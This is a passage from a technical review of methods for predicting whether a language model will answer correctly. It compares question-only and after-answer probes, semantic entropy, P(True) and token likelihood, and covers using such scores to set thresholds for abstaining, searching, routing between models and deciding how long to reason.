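One score computed after answering is the mean log-probability of the answer's tokens. For two tokens with probabilities 0.9 and 0.4, it is −0.51, equivalent to a probability of 0.6 per token. Averaging stops long answers from scoring low merely because they have more tokens. In *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors*, Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues (2026) measured an AUROC of 0.76 for this score on 7,227 trivia questions that Gemma 3 27B answered with greedy decoding. The model's stated confidence after answering had an AUROC of 0.74. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues' question-only probes reached 0.73 to 0.83 on trivia with other models, so waiting for the answer doesn't guarantee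 a better prediction.

A weakness of token likelihood is that it mixes uncertainty about facts with uncertainty about wording. "Paris" and "It's Paris" mean the same thing, but the model has to divide its probability between them.

P(True), which Kadavath and colleagues studied alongside P(IK), avoids this problem. It shows the model a question with a proposed answer, asks whether the answer is true, and uses the probability of the token that stands for "true" as the score. In the version that Kossen and colleagues tested, the prompt also lists ten other sampled answers to the question. The prompt begins with ten worked examples in the same format, each stating whether the proposed answer was right.

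Using only the model's yes-or-no reply would let most errors through. When Gemma checked its own trivia answers, it approved 98% of the right ones and 68% of the wrong ones, which corresponds to an AUROC of 0.65. On a subset of 1,929 questions, it accepted 59% of its own wrong answers, but only 31% of plausible wrong answers invented by another model and 2% of unrelated ones. This difference could arise without any bias toward its own answers, because its errors are concentrated on questions where it lacks the fact, while most of the invented answers were for questions it could answer.

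A probe can also read the hidden states of the answer's tokens. According to Alkiek and colleagues' summary, *LLMs Know More Than They Show* (Orgad, Toker and colleagues, 2025) found that the signal is concentrated in the tokens that state the answer and that such probes transfer poorly between datasets.

### Semantic entropy

Sebastian Farquhar and colleagues developed semantic entropy to measure how much a model's answers differ in meaning. As Kossen and colleagues used it, the method has three steps:

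1. Sample ten answers to the question at temperature 1.
2. Group the answers by meaning. A separate language model checks whether one answer implies another, and two answers go in the same group if each implies the other.
3. Find the share p of the answers in each group, and compute the entropy H = −(p₁ log p₁ + p₂ log p₂ + …).

If seven of ten answers are Paris, two are Lyon and one is Nice, the entropy is 0.80. It would be 0 if all ten were the same and 2.30 if all ten were different.

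Semantic entropy gives a question the same score whichever answer the user receives. In the example, it is 0.80 whether the system delivers "Paris" or "Nice". The ceiling above therefore also applies to semantic entropy if the system samples the delivered answer separately, even though computing the entropy requires several generated answers. A score that uses the delivered answer's share of the samples, 0.7 for "Paris" and 0.1 for "Nice", avoids this ceiling.

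### Probes that predict semantic entropy

Ten extra answers per question are expensive, so Kossen and colleagues trained linear probes to predict the entropy from one hidden state. They first converted each entropy into a label of "high" or "low". To set the threshold, they minimized the total squared distance of the entropies from the average of their group:

Σ (H − average of the low group)² + Σ (H − average of the high group)²

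They then fitted a logistic regression to these labels, using about 2,000 questions for short answers and 1,000 for long ones. The method needs sampled answers for training, but no reference answers or grading.

The researchers read the hidden state at either the last prompt token or the last token of a greedy answer. The probes predicted high or low entropy with an AUROC between 0.7 and 0.95 after the answer, depending on the model and dataset, and did only slightly worse before it. This is expected because the prompt fixes the probabilities of all the possible answers and the entropy summarizes those probabilities, so seeing one of the answers adds little.

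Another test checked whether the probe, applied here at the end of the answer, tracks changes in the model's uncertainty. Adding a relevant passage to trivia questions raised Llama 2 7B's accuracy from 26% to 78% and lowered its average semantic entropy from 1.84 to 0.50. The probe's predicted probabilities of high entropy, which had been concentrated around 0.9, also fell, even though its training data contained no passages.

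Kossen and colleagues also compared these entropy probes with probes trained on correctness, since predicting entropy is different from predicting errors. On question sets like the training data, the two were about equally good at detecting wrong answers, with AUROC differences of −2.0 to +2.8 points. On new question sets, the entropy probes did better in all six comparisons, by 2.2 to 10.5 points. Semantic entropy itself and P(True) did better still, but both require generating ten extra answers.

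All these comparisons used the hidden state at the end of the answer. For the last prompt token, Kossen and colleagues report how well probes predict correctness on familiar question sets only. On those sets, correctness probes trained on hidden states from before a short answer performed similarly to those trained on states from after it. It remains to be tested whether entropy probes also transfer better than correctness probes before the answer.

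The choice of layer may explain part of the entropy probes' advantage. In the summary results for Mistral 7B, the entropy probes are on layers 28 to 32, while the correctness probes are on layers 12 to 16. But layer choice can't explain all of the advantage, since the entropy probes for Llama 2 7B transferred better across a range of layers.

Kossen and colleagues suggest that entropy transfers better because it is a property of the model, while correctness also depends on outside facts and noisy grading. But for the same reason, an entropy probe cannot detect confident errors. If the model gives the same false answer ten times, the entropy is 0, and even an ideal entropy probe would not flag the error.

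### The same model before and after its answer

Alkiek and colleagues made the most direct comparison between a forecast and a score computed after the answer. They fitted logistic regressions to Qwen 3.5 4B's hidden states at the last prompt token and at the last answer token. The multiple-choice questions came from MedQA and MedMCQA, two sets of medical exam questions, and from BBH, a collection of reasoning puzzles. The model answered them with its reasoning mode off and then on. The baseline was ModernBERT, a text classifier that saw only the question.

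| AUROC | Text-only baseline | Last prompt token | End of answer | Last prompt token, fine-tuned | End of answer, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedQA, reasoning off | 0.540 | 0.594 | 0.716 | 0.639 | 0.840 |
| MedQA, reasoning on | 0.539 | 0.572 | 0.812 | 0.610 | 0.818 |
| MedMCQA, reasoning off | 0.573 | 0.611 | 0.680 | 0.655 | 0.759 |
| MedMCQA, reasoning on | 0.574 | 0.645 | 0.716 | 0.659 | 0.746 |
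| BBH, reasoning off | 0.714 | 0.735 | 0.752 | 0.762 | 0.914 |
| BBH, reasoning on | 0.805 | 0.828 | 0.852 | 0.855 | 0.928 |

The last two columns are for a version of the model that the researchers fine-tuned with an adapter to predict correctness at both positions.

Reading at the end of the answer worked better in every row of the table. Without fine-tuning, its average lead was 0.18 on MedQA, 0.07 on MedMCQA and only 0.02 on BBH. The lead is smallest on BBH because much of the difficulty is visible in the question. For example, some of the puzzles come in versions with three, five or seven objects to track. Medical questions contain fewer such clues, and success on them depends more on whether the model knows the relevant fact. Alkiek and colleagues report that the text-only baseline's AUROC, averaged over both modes, is 0.74 on BBH and 0.53 on MedQA, slightly below the single training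 runs in the table.

Fine-tuning changed this pattern. With reasoning off, the AUROC at the end of the answer on BBH rose from 0.752 to 0.914, while the AUROC at the last prompt token rose by at most 0.045 in any row. The average lead on BBH grew to 0.11, slightly more than the 0.10 on MedMCQA. One possible reason is that training can teach a model to check its finished work, but at the last prompt token the model hasn't done the work yet.

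Some of the lead comes from how the model answered. It sampled its answers at a temperature of 0.6, so the ceiling on question-only scores applies. The model was also prompted to give some reasoning before the final letter, even with the reasoning mode off, and those MedQA answers averaged 565 tokens. In Kossen and colleagues' experiments, probes did about equally well before and after the answer, and the short answers averaged 15 characters. The tasks differ in other ways too, but the contrast suggests that waiting for the answer helps more when the model reasons in it.

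The lead was smaller for larger models. Between the fine-tuned versions of Qwen 3.5 with 2 and 27 billion parameters, it fell from 0.173 to 0.106 on MedQA, from 0.105 to 0.053 on MedMCQA and from 0.120 to 0.051 on BBH. Small differences may not mean much, because two separately fine-tuned versions of the 4-billion-parameter model differed by 0.02 to 0.05 at the last prompt token on the same tasks. In the other two model families that Alkiek and colleagues tested, Gemma 4 and Cogito, scores taken at the end of the answer were again better on all three datasets, by 0.03 to 0.16.

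A more elaborate forecast can still beat a simple after-answer probe, as Mrykhin and Malykh's trained prompt vectors did in eight of nine tests.

### A signal just after the answer

Kumaran and colleagues studied what a model's hidden states contain immediately after an answer. They showed Gemma 3 27B a trivia question with the answer it had given, followed by a line break and an instruction to reply Y or N to whether the answer was correct. They trained a probe on the hidden state at the line break, which can reflect the question and the answer but not the instruction, because the instruction comes later.

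The probe predicted whether the model would say Y or N with an AUROC of 0.986, and with 0.958 when the answer was wrong. The verdict was therefore largely settled before the model read the request for one. To test whether the model uses this information, the researchers blanked out the answer's content, which left the model almost unable to tell its right answers from its wrong ones. Restoring only the original layer-30 hidden state at the line break recovered about 74% of that ability. Erasing only that state had no effect, so the answer's tokens must carry the information too.

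These AUROCs are much higher than any for predicting correctness because they are for predicting the model's verdict on its own answer. Since Gemma approved 68% of its errors, even a perfect forecast of its verdict would miss most of them. Kumaran and colleagues don't report how well the line-break state predicts whether the first answer was right, so their figures can't be compared with those for a question-only probe.

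The researchers compared the signal with P(IK) by measuring the success rate over 20 sampled answers to each question and training a second probe to predict it. The directions of the two probes were almost exactly at right angles, and the researchers concluded that the error signal is independent of what the model knows about the question in general. This conclusion is too strong, because two probes at right angles can still give correlated scores when the numbers in a hidden state vary together.

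Their other test is more convincing. They used the measured success rate, the Y or N verdict, the stated confidence and the token likelihood to predict whether the model's second attempt would be right. Adding the line-break probe's score raised the AUROC from 0.915 to 0.934, so the hidden state after the answer contained some information that even the measured success rate lacked.

The line-break state also weakly predicted which errors the model could fix. Among 856 wrong answers that Gemma changed on its second attempt, the probe predicted whether the new answer would be right with an AUROC of 0.614. A combination of token likelihood, stated confidence and the strength of the verdict had an AUROC of 0.475, no better than guessing.

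### When a forecast beats repeated sampling

Sampling does not always predict correctness better than a probe. *Factual Confidence of LLMs* (Mahaut, Aina and colleagues, 2024) compared five ways of predicting whether eight models from the Falcon and Mistral families would answer PopQA questions correctly. One was a question-only probe, a small neural network that takes the hidden state at layer 24 as input. Another sampled ten answers and measured how much they agreed.

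The probe did best for every model. The other methods, including the one based on ten samples, were close to chance or below it for all but one model. The scores are areas under the precision-recall curve, so they can't be compared directly with an AUROC. Chance on this measure equals the share of questions answered correctly, which was between 0.11 and 0.27.

This seems to contradict Kossen and colleagues, who found that sampling outperformed probes. The main difference is probably the training data. Mahaut and colleagues trained their probe on about 11,000 graded PopQA questions and tested it on other PopQA questions. PopQA also covers many obscure subjects, so a probe can learn a lot from how familiar a name is. Kossen and colleagues' clearest results for sampling came from question sets the probes had not been trained on, where a method that needs little or no training has an advantage.

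Mahaut and colleagues also tested whether rewording a question changes the score. They generated paraphrases with another language model, kept those with the same meaning, and recalculated each method's results. Overall performance was stable. The question-only probe varied most, with a standard deviation of at most 3 percentage points across sets of paraphrases.

A probe's overall performance can stay stable across paraphrases even when its scores for individual facts vary widely. A related probe estimated whether a statement such as "Paris is a city in France" was true. For many facts, its score hardly changed with the wording. For some, the standard deviation across paraphrases reached 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1, meaning the probe classified the fact as true in one wording and false in another. Mahaut and colleagues did not publish the same breakdown for the question-only probe. A builder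 can check for this by scoring several paraphrases of each test question. Each paraphrase requires one pass over the prompt and no generated answer.

### What hidden states add to simpler features

A probe's AUROC doesn't show how much it would improve a system that already has other information. Li, Ma and Wang (2026), in *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses*, measured this for hidden states at the answer's tokens. They first built a combined baseline from five groups of features:

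- which answer the model gave
- the answer's length and format
- its text
- token probabilities and agreement among sampled answers
- the prompt

They then added the hidden-state probe's score and compared the AUROC with and without it. The questions were about computer security. In one task, the model had to recall the catalogue number of an attack technique or software weakness, and the answer counted as wrong if it included a nonexistent number. The other task was multiple-choice.

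| Model and task | Baseline | Hidden states alone | Both | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, recall | 0.989 | 0.944 | 0.991 | 0.002 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, recall | 0.971 | 0.915 | 0.975 | 0.004 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, multiple choice | 0.820 | 0.829 | 0.849 | 0.029 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, multiple choice | 0.747 | 0.792 | 0.806 | 0.060 |

All four gains are statistically significant, but far smaller than the hidden states' results on their own would suggest. Llama's gain on multiple choice fell from 0.060 to 0.039 when the baseline also included the full text of its response.

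The recall task is a poor guide to other questions because a classifier can learn which catalogue numbers exist. For Qwen, the number alone gave an AUROC of 0.983, which left almost no room for improvement. The multiple-choice results are more informative. On those questions, the prompt's text barely helped predict whether Qwen would be correct, with an AUROC of 0.578, while token probabilities and sampling alone gave 0.826. If the baseline had left out token probabilities and sampling, hidden states would have appeared to raise the AUROC by 0.257.

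Qwen usually replied with a single letter, so the probabilities of the four letters were available as soon as it had processed the question, and a question-only system could have used them too. Anyone who builds a probe for multiple-choice questions should compare it with the gap between the two highest letter probabilities, which requires no extra model run and no training. This only works if the model gives the letter first. Llama usually wrote an explanation, with a median response of 886 characters.

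Li and colleagues took their hidden states from the answer, so their gains don't apply directly to the last prompt token. But a developer can use the same method there by fitting one predictor to the question's text and the first-token probabilities, fitting a second that also includes the probe's score, and reporting the difference in performance.

### Time and computing

Ji and colleagues timed several methods with Llama 2 7B in 2024. Their probe took 0.05 seconds per query, a likelihood-based method took 1.36 seconds, and generating up to 50 tokens took 3.37 seconds. The likelihood-based method measured how predictable the query was, so it also used only the question. Both that method and the probe's hidden state require one pass over the query, so the large gap between 0.05 and 1.36 seconds may mean that the probe's time excludes that pass.

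Alkiek and colleagues (2026) timed Qwen 3.5 4B on MedQA questions using an NVIDIA A40 graphics processor. Reading a question and running the probe took 0.08 seconds. A complete answer took 9.8 seconds with reasoning mode off, about 120 times as long, and 81 seconds with it on, about 1,000 times as long.

These ratios depend almost entirely on the length of the answer. The same model generated one token in about 0.017 seconds, so a five-token answer would have taken about 0.09 seconds, roughly as long as reading the question. For short factual answers, a system therefore often has time to generate the answer, hide it from the user and use a better score. A forecast saves much more time when the model would otherwise write a long solution.

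Scores based on several answers take more computation, although a server can generate the answers in parallel. Semantic entropy also requires the second language model to compare the answers' meanings. If ten answers all differ, grouping them means comparing 45 pairs in both directions, which takes up to 90 checks.

The table below lists the main options. Only the first two accuracy figures come from the same model and questions. They are averages over both reasoning modes, without fine-tuning.

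| Score | When it is available | Cost beyond reading the question | Accuracy | Data needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question-only probe | Before the answer | One dot product | AUROC of 0.58 on MedQA and 0.78 on BBH in Alkiek and colleagues' tests | Graded answers |
| Probe at the end of the answer | After one answer | One answer and one dot product | AUROC of 0.76 on MedQA and 0.80 on BBH in the same tests | Graded answers |
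| Token likelihood | After one answer | One answer | AUROC of 0.76 on trivia in Kumaran and colleagues' tests | None |
| Semantic entropy probe | Before or after one answer | One dot product, plus the answer if read after it | After the answer, 2 to 11 points above correctness probes on new question sets in Kossen and colleagues' tests | Ten ungraded answers per training question |
| Semantic entropy | After several answers | Ten answers and up to 90 checks of meaning | Better than both kinds of probe on new question sets in the same tests | None |
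| P(True) with sampled answers | After several answers | Ten sampled answers, the proposed answer and one more prompt to read | Better than both kinds of probe on new question sets in the same tests | About ten graded examples |

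## Setting a threshold and acting on the score

A forecast is useful only if the system does something different when the score is low. It might decline to answer, search for the fact, use a larger model or reason for longer. Each of these has a drawback, so the right threshold depends on how bad each possible outcome would be.

### Deriving the threshold from costs

Suppose a wrong answer costs 10, in any unit, and a search costs 1. After a search, the model still gets 10% of its answers wrong. If p is the predicted chance that the model is right without searching, the expected costs are

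- answering directly: 10 × (1 − p)
- searching first: 1 + 10 × 0.1 = 2

Searching is cheaper when 10 × (1 − p) is more than 2, which means when p is below 0.8. If a wrong answer costs C and an action costs a and leaves an error rate of e, the threshold is

t = 1 − e − a/C

A refusal can't be wrong, so its e is 0. If refusing has a penalty of 3, it is better than answering directly when p is below 0.7. But a system that can also search would never refuse in this example, because searching has a penalty of only 2.

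Assuming the same error rate after a search for every question is crude, because an obscure fact may be hard to find as well as hard to remember. If the builder can also predict the chance of a correct answer after a search, the system should search when doing so would raise that chance by more than a/C, which is 0.1 here.

### What a badly calibrated score costs

Suppose 1,000 questions fall into three groups. The model answers correctly 95% of the time on 600 of them, 70% of the time on another 200 and 30% of the time on the remaining 200. The table applies the 0.8 threshold to several sets of forecasts.

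| Forecasts for the three groups | Questions searched | Total cost |
|---|---|---|
| None, always answer directly | 0 | 2,300 |
| None, always search | 1,000 | 2,000 |
| Accurate: 0.95, 0.70, 0.30 | 400 | 1,100 |
| Too high for the middle group: 0.95, 0.85, 0.30 | 200 | 1,300 |
| All a fifth too low: 0.76, 0.56, 0.24 | 1,000 | 2,000 |
| The overall success rate for every question: 0.77 | 1,000 | 2,000 |

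The forecasts that are a fifth too low have the same AUROC as the accurate ones, but they make the system search every time, so it gains nothing from them. The constant forecast is perfectly calibrated but equally useless. Calibration matters most near the threshold, because an error changes the system's decision only if it moves the forecast across the threshold. For example, the system would still search if the forecast for the hardest group were 0.5 instead of 0.3.

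### Calibrating on held-out questions

The graded questions used to turn scores into probabilities should be separate from those used to fit the probe. *LLMs Encode Their Failures* uses Platt scaling, which fits an S-shaped curve with two adjustable numbers and so needs fewer questions than isotonic regression. Scores taken before the answer may need more correction than those taken after it. In *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models* (2026), probes reading hidden states from before the solution had larger calibration errors at most layers than probes reading states from after it.

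A builder can also set the threshold without calibrated probabilities, by trying many thresholds on the held-out questions and keeping the one with the lowest total cost. This works with any score that ranks questions well, but the builder has to repeat the search if the costs change. With calibrated probabilities, the builder only has to recalculate t.

Some applications have a target error rate instead of a cost. Ashok and May (2025), in *Language Models Can Predict Their Own Behavior*, trained probes on the prompt's hidden states to predict what Llama 3.1 8B would do, such as which option it would choose after writing an explanation. They chose the lowest threshold above which the probe was right at least 90% of the time on held-out questions. If no threshold met the target, the system ignored the probe. On 27 classification datasets, returning the probe's confident predictions without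 generating any text cut computation by 65% on average and reduced accuracy by at most 1.4 percentage points.

Ashok and May use conformal prediction, whose guarantees hold only if new questions resemble the held-out ones. Even then, a threshold that just reaches 90% accuracy on one sample can fall short on the next. In their test of whether an answer would follow a required data format, the probe's accuracy on confident predictions fell as low as 84%. If 90 of 100 held-out predictions above a threshold are right, the true accuracy could plausibly be between 83% and 94%. A careful builder would choose a threshold for which the lower end of that range meets the target.

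A well-chosen threshold can't make up for a weak predictor. Ashok and May report that their probes could often predict which multiple-choice answer the model would give, but failed to predict whether that answer would be wrong.

### Declining to answer

Raising the threshold for answering usually lowers the error rate, but it also lowers coverage, the share of questions the system answers. In *Towards Fully Exploiting LLM Internal States to Enhance Knowledge Boundary Perception*, Ni, Bi and colleagues (2025) trained small neural networks on hidden states from a middle layer of the language model, using 1,000 questions the model got right and 1,000 it got wrong. Their results for Llama 3 8B on Natural Questions imply the following trade-off.

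| Rule for answering | Questions answered | Share of those answers that are wrong | Share of all right answers kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always answer | 100% | 72.5% | 100% |
| Question-only score predicts success | 17.4% | 46.1% | 34.0% |
| Score at the end of the answer predicts success | 21.5% | 44.7% | 43.1% |

With the question-only score, the system withholds about two thirds of the answers that would have been correct, and nearly half of the answers it gives are still wrong. The after-answer score keeps more correct answers at a similar error rate, but the model has to write every answer before it can be scored.

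Ni and colleagues emphasize alignment, the share of questions on which the prediction matches the outcome. The question-only score reached 73.8% alignment, but refusing every question would have reached 72.5%, because the model is wrong that often. Error rates at several levels of coverage are a better way to judge a system that abstains.

### Deciding when to search

Searching for every question can reduce accuracy, because irrelevant pages may mislead the model. In *Adaptive Retrieval without Self-Knowledge?* (2025), Moskvoretskii, Lysyuk and colleagues compared 35 methods for deciding when to search, testing them with Llama 3.1 8B on six question sets. One method, SeaKR, monitors the model's internal states. Others use simple uncertainty scores, such as the highest token entropy in a first answer written without searching.

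Marina, Ivanov and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-Independent Adaptive RAG*, used the same model and question sets to test triggers that need no access to the model's states. They trained classifiers on features such as the popularity of the entities in a question or the question's type (for example, count or comparison).

| When the system searches | TriviaQA accuracy | Searches per question | Natural Questions accuracy | Searches per question |
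|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 63.6% | 0 | 44.6% | 0 |
| Always | 61.0% | 1 | 49.6% | 1 |
| High entropy in a first answer | 65.0% | 0.22 | 50.6% | 0.73 |
| SeaKR | 65.6% | 1.00 | 40.6% | 1.00 |
| Question type | 64.0% | 0.29 | 49.6% | 0.88 |
| Perfect decisions | 73.6% | 0.36 | 60.8% | 0.55 |

Each test had 500 questions, so differences of one or two points could be chance. On TriviaQA, the three triggers reach similar accuracy, although SeaKR calls the language model almost 15 times per question and the question-type trigger calls it once. The decisions all three make are far from perfect.

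SeaKR predicted well which TriviaQA questions the model would get wrong, with an AUROC of 0.78 against 0.71 for the entropy score. On the multi-step questions of 2WikiMultihopQA, its AUROC was only 0.37. Accuracy on this set was 45.6% with the best pipeline and 38.4% with the best uncertainty score, although Moskvoretskii and colleagues describe simple uncertainty scores as comparable to complex pipelines on such questions. That pipeline searched about three times per question, so its advantage may come from the extra searches rather than a better trigger.

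Predicting that the model will fail isn't the same as predicting that a search will help. Dado, Carmel and Kurland (2026), in *Predicting the Benefit of Retrieval Augmentation in Open-Domain Question Answering*, predict the benefit directly:

gain = log(answer quality with search / answer quality without search)

The Internal Prober processes the question alone and then with five retrieved passages, using a separate adapter for each. It estimates both qualities before the model writes anything. It can't avoid the search because it needs the passages, so its estimates are used to decide whether the model should use what the search found.

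For Falcon 3 10B on TriviaQA, with a basic keyword search, the predicted gain correlated at 0.52 with the actual gain. A text classifier that read the question and passages reached 0.40, and one that also read both finished answers reached 0.65. Statistics on how rare the question's words are, which are available before the search, were almost useless.

Better predictions led to only slightly better answers. With GPT-4o as the judge, average answer quality on TriviaQA, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.764 when the model always used the passages, 0.770 with the text classifier and 0.781 with the Internal Prober. On HotpotQA, the prober scored 0.003 higher than always using the passages. Choosing when to use the passages also tended to help less with a stronger search system, whose passages are less often misleading.

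A short draft can be an alternative that takes little compute. Dado and colleagues found that letting the model write about eight tokens of each answer brought the prober's predictions close to those of the classifier that read both finished answers. *Retrieval as a Decision* (2025) needs no training. The model writes a few tokens without searching, and the system searches if their average uncertainty is above a threshold. *Probing-RAG* (2024) uses a hidden-state probe, but the probe reads states recorded while the model generates an answer. A question-only probe is worth including in a search system only if it beats these methods, as well as triggers based on popularity and question type.

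### Choosing a model

A system with several models can send each question to the one with the best balance of predicted success and cost. *LLMs Encode Their Failures* fits a probe for each model and chooses the model with the highest value of

predicted success − λ × expected cost

where the costs are rescaled to run from 0 to 1 and λ is the price of cost in units of success. The test used two models with 7 billion parameters and gpt-oss-20b at three levels of reasoning effort. Each model answered five times, and its most common answer counted. The table shows results for the 5,000 test problems in MATH.

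| Choice of model | Accuracy | Total cost |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b, low effort | 86.6% | $4.00 |
| gpt-oss-20b, medium effort | 91.4% | $11.78 |
| gpt-oss-20b, high effort | 92.0% | $40.00 |
| Probes, λ = 0.10 | 92.1% | $12.56 |
| Probes, λ = 0.02 | 92.8% | $20.46 |
| Perfect choice | 95.7% | $6.44 |

The probes match the accuracy of high effort at about 69% lower cost, which the paper rounds to 70%. But high effort is a poor baseline, because it costs more than three times as much as medium effort and raises accuracy by only 0.6 points. Compared with always using medium effort, the probes raise accuracy by 0.7 points and cost 7% more. The most useful result may be the 92.8% accuracy, which is higher than that of any model used alone and was reached at half the cost of high effort.

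The advantage depends on how much the models differ. On GSM8K, the cheaper of the two most accurate models solved 94.5% of problems for $0.43, while matching that accuracy with the probes cost $0.47. On the 2025 AIME competition, the probes matched the best model's 93.3% for about 35% less, but the test had only 30 problems. The paper reports results for many values of λ on the test problems. Anyone deploying the system has to choose λ in advance, so their savings may be smaller.

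Every candidate model has to process the question before the system can compare their forecasts. The probes' costs on MATH include this step, which adds little compared with generating a long solution. The server also has to keep all the models available.

### Deciding how long to reason

The Alkiek and colleagues policy, HARISSA, combines a question-only score with an after-answer score. It orders the available ways of answering from cheapest to most expensive, then works as follows:

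1. If the question-only score for the cheapest way is below a skip threshold, move to the next way without generating anything.
2. Otherwise, generate an answer and score it. If the score reaches a stop threshold, keep the answer. If it doesn't, discard the answer and move on.
3. If no earlier answer passes, generate one with the most expensive way and keep it.
4. If the kept answer's score is below a deferral threshold, give the question to a person.

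The researchers chose the skip and stop thresholds on held-out questions to minimize

share of wrong answers + λ × average seconds + μ × share deferred

where λ is the price of a second and μ the price of a deferral. For a device running only Qwen 3.5 4B, they treated one percentage point of accuracy as worth 10 seconds. The model could answer directly or reason first. The table gives results on MedQA with deferral turned off. The last column shows the accuracy a system would get by choosing between the two at random, with the same average time.

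| Policy | Accuracy | Seconds per question | Random choice at the same time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always answer directly | 78.8% | 9.8 | – |
| Always reason | 86.2% | 81.0 | – |
| Question-only score, no answer check | 85.2% | 55.1 | 83.5% |
| Full policy | 85.7% | 33.0 | 81.2% |

The full policy scores within half a point of always reasoning and takes about 40% as long. The question-only score beats random choice by 1.7 points, while the full policy beats random choice by 4.5, so most of the benefit comes from checking finished answers.

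The full policy on the device doesn't use the question-only score. The selected skip threshold was 0 on all three question sets, so the model always wrote a direct answer first. Leaving accuracy aside, skipping an answer that takes t₁ seconds saves time only if its chance of passing the check is below t₁/t₂, where t₂ is the time for the next option. Here that is 9.8/81, or 12%. The direct answers are right 79% of the time, and a weak probe can rarely give strong evidence that a particular answer's chance of passing is below 12%.

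A separate run with the skip removed got 86.6% at 39.7 seconds. With a skip threshold of 0, the two versions should behave identically, so they must differ in some other way, such as training or the stop threshold. A difference of about a point between versions is therefore weak evidence about any one part of the policy.

### When skipping helps

The question-only score was more useful on a server with four sizes of Qwen 3.5, from 2 to 27 billion parameters. The smallest takes 5.8 seconds per MedQA question and the next takes 9.8, so skipping the smallest saves time on average if its answer has less than a 59% chance of passing. Its chance is often lower than that, since it gets only 45.6% of the questions right. At two of the prices that Alkiek and colleagues tried, the selected skip threshold was 0.60.

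Removing the skip lowered the server's MedQA accuracy from 81.8% to 75.5% and raised the average time from 11.6 to 13.3 seconds. But much of the skip's benefit comes from avoiding a model that is usually a bad choice. Always using the 4-billion-parameter model gave 78.8% in 9.8 seconds, which was more accurate and faster than choosing a size by the question-only score alone (77.3% in 10.1 seconds). On MedMCQA, always using that model was 2.9 points more accurate than the full policy and took only 0.7 seconds longer.

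The question-only score does better on BBH, a set of reasoning puzzles whose difficulty is often visible in the question. It reaches 88.4% in 7.8 seconds without checking any answers, while the 9-billion-parameter model alone reaches 87.3% in 9.8 seconds. A builder should compare any such policy with the best single model that takes the same amount of time, not only with the fastest and slowest models.

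The policy uses the after-answer score to decide which questions to defer to a person. On the device, deferring 8.7% of MedQA questions reduced the wrong answers delivered from 14.3% of all questions to 9.7%. On the server, the same rule deferred none, although 18.2% of the answers were wrong. The researchers had set the deferral threshold equal to the stop threshold, so an answer that passed the stop check could not fail the deferral check. The policy could defer only the largest model's answers, and on the server it never used that model for MedQA. A separate deferral threshold would avoid this problem.

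### Changing the hidden state before the answer

A system can also try to prevent the predicted error. Alnuhait, Kirtane and colleagues (2024), in *FACTCHECKMATE*, average the hidden states of all the prompt's tokens at one layer, and a small neural network uses this average to predict whether the answer will be factual. If the predicted chance is 0.3 or lower, a second network g changes the last prompt token's hidden state h before the model starts to answer:

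h_new = h + g(h)

The researchers trained g with a target for each question. For questions the model had answered correctly, the target was the original h, so g learned to leave h unchanged. For questions it had answered wrongly, the target was the model's final hidden state after processing the question followed by the correct answer.

On Natural Questions, the question-only classifier was right 70% to 77% of the time, depending on the model. GPT-4o then compared answers with and without the change. For every model, the changed version won at least 60% of these comparisons, and its win rate was on average 34.4% higher than the original's. A judge can prefer one wrong answer to another, so this doesn't mean that errors fell by 34.4%. GPT-4o agreed moderately with the researchers' own judgements (kappa of 0.6). The method added only about 3 seconds to runs of 400 prompts that took around four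 minutes.

Such methods may help less when the model lacks the fact, and searching is then a more promising response. In later experiments by Simhi and colleagues, steering corrected fewer errors on facts the models had never got right than on facts they had previously answered correctly. Changing hidden states can also make right answers wrong, since the classifier will sometimes flag a question the model would have answered correctly. An evaluation should count these new errors too.

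### Keeping the predictor accurate

The builder should refit the predictor after a model update and recheck it after a change to the system prompt. Alnuhait and colleagues found in early experiments that their classifier did worse on the states of a model it was not trained for.

Changing the questions can do as much damage. In *LLMs Encode Their Failures*, a probe for gpt-oss-20b at medium reasoning effort had an AUROC of 0.850 on MATH when trained on MATH, but 0.540 when trained on GSM8K. For Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the same change in training data lowered the AUROC only from 0.846 to 0.794. The loss is hard to predict, so the builder has to measure it.

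When Moskvoretskii and colleagues applied search triggers to new question sets, answer accuracy usually fell by less than 4%, but the systems tended to search more often. A team that tracked only accuracy could miss the rise in search costs.

If the system searches whenever the forecast is below 0.8, the builder also can't tell whether direct answers to those questions would have been right. To find out, the builder can generate direct answers to a small random share of questions, whatever their scores, and grade those answers without showing them to users. Near a forecast of 0.8, about 250 graded answers are enough to estimate the success rate to within 5 percentage points, at two standard errors.

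Those answers should be used to check both calibration and ranking. If the AUROC is stable but the forecasts are too high or too low, refitting the function that converts scores to probabilities is enough. If the AUROC has fallen, the probe needs refitting. If only the harm from errors or the cost of searches has changed, only the threshold needs to change.

All of this requires hidden states, which users of closed models can't access. Dado and colleagues list this as a limitation of their prober. The company that runs a closed model could compute a question-only score and return it with each answer. If it doesn't, users can train a text-only predictor on the model's graded answers, or use an open model's hidden states to predict the closed model's success. Both approaches can learn which questions the closed model tends to get wrong, but they can't use its internal computation on a particular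 question.
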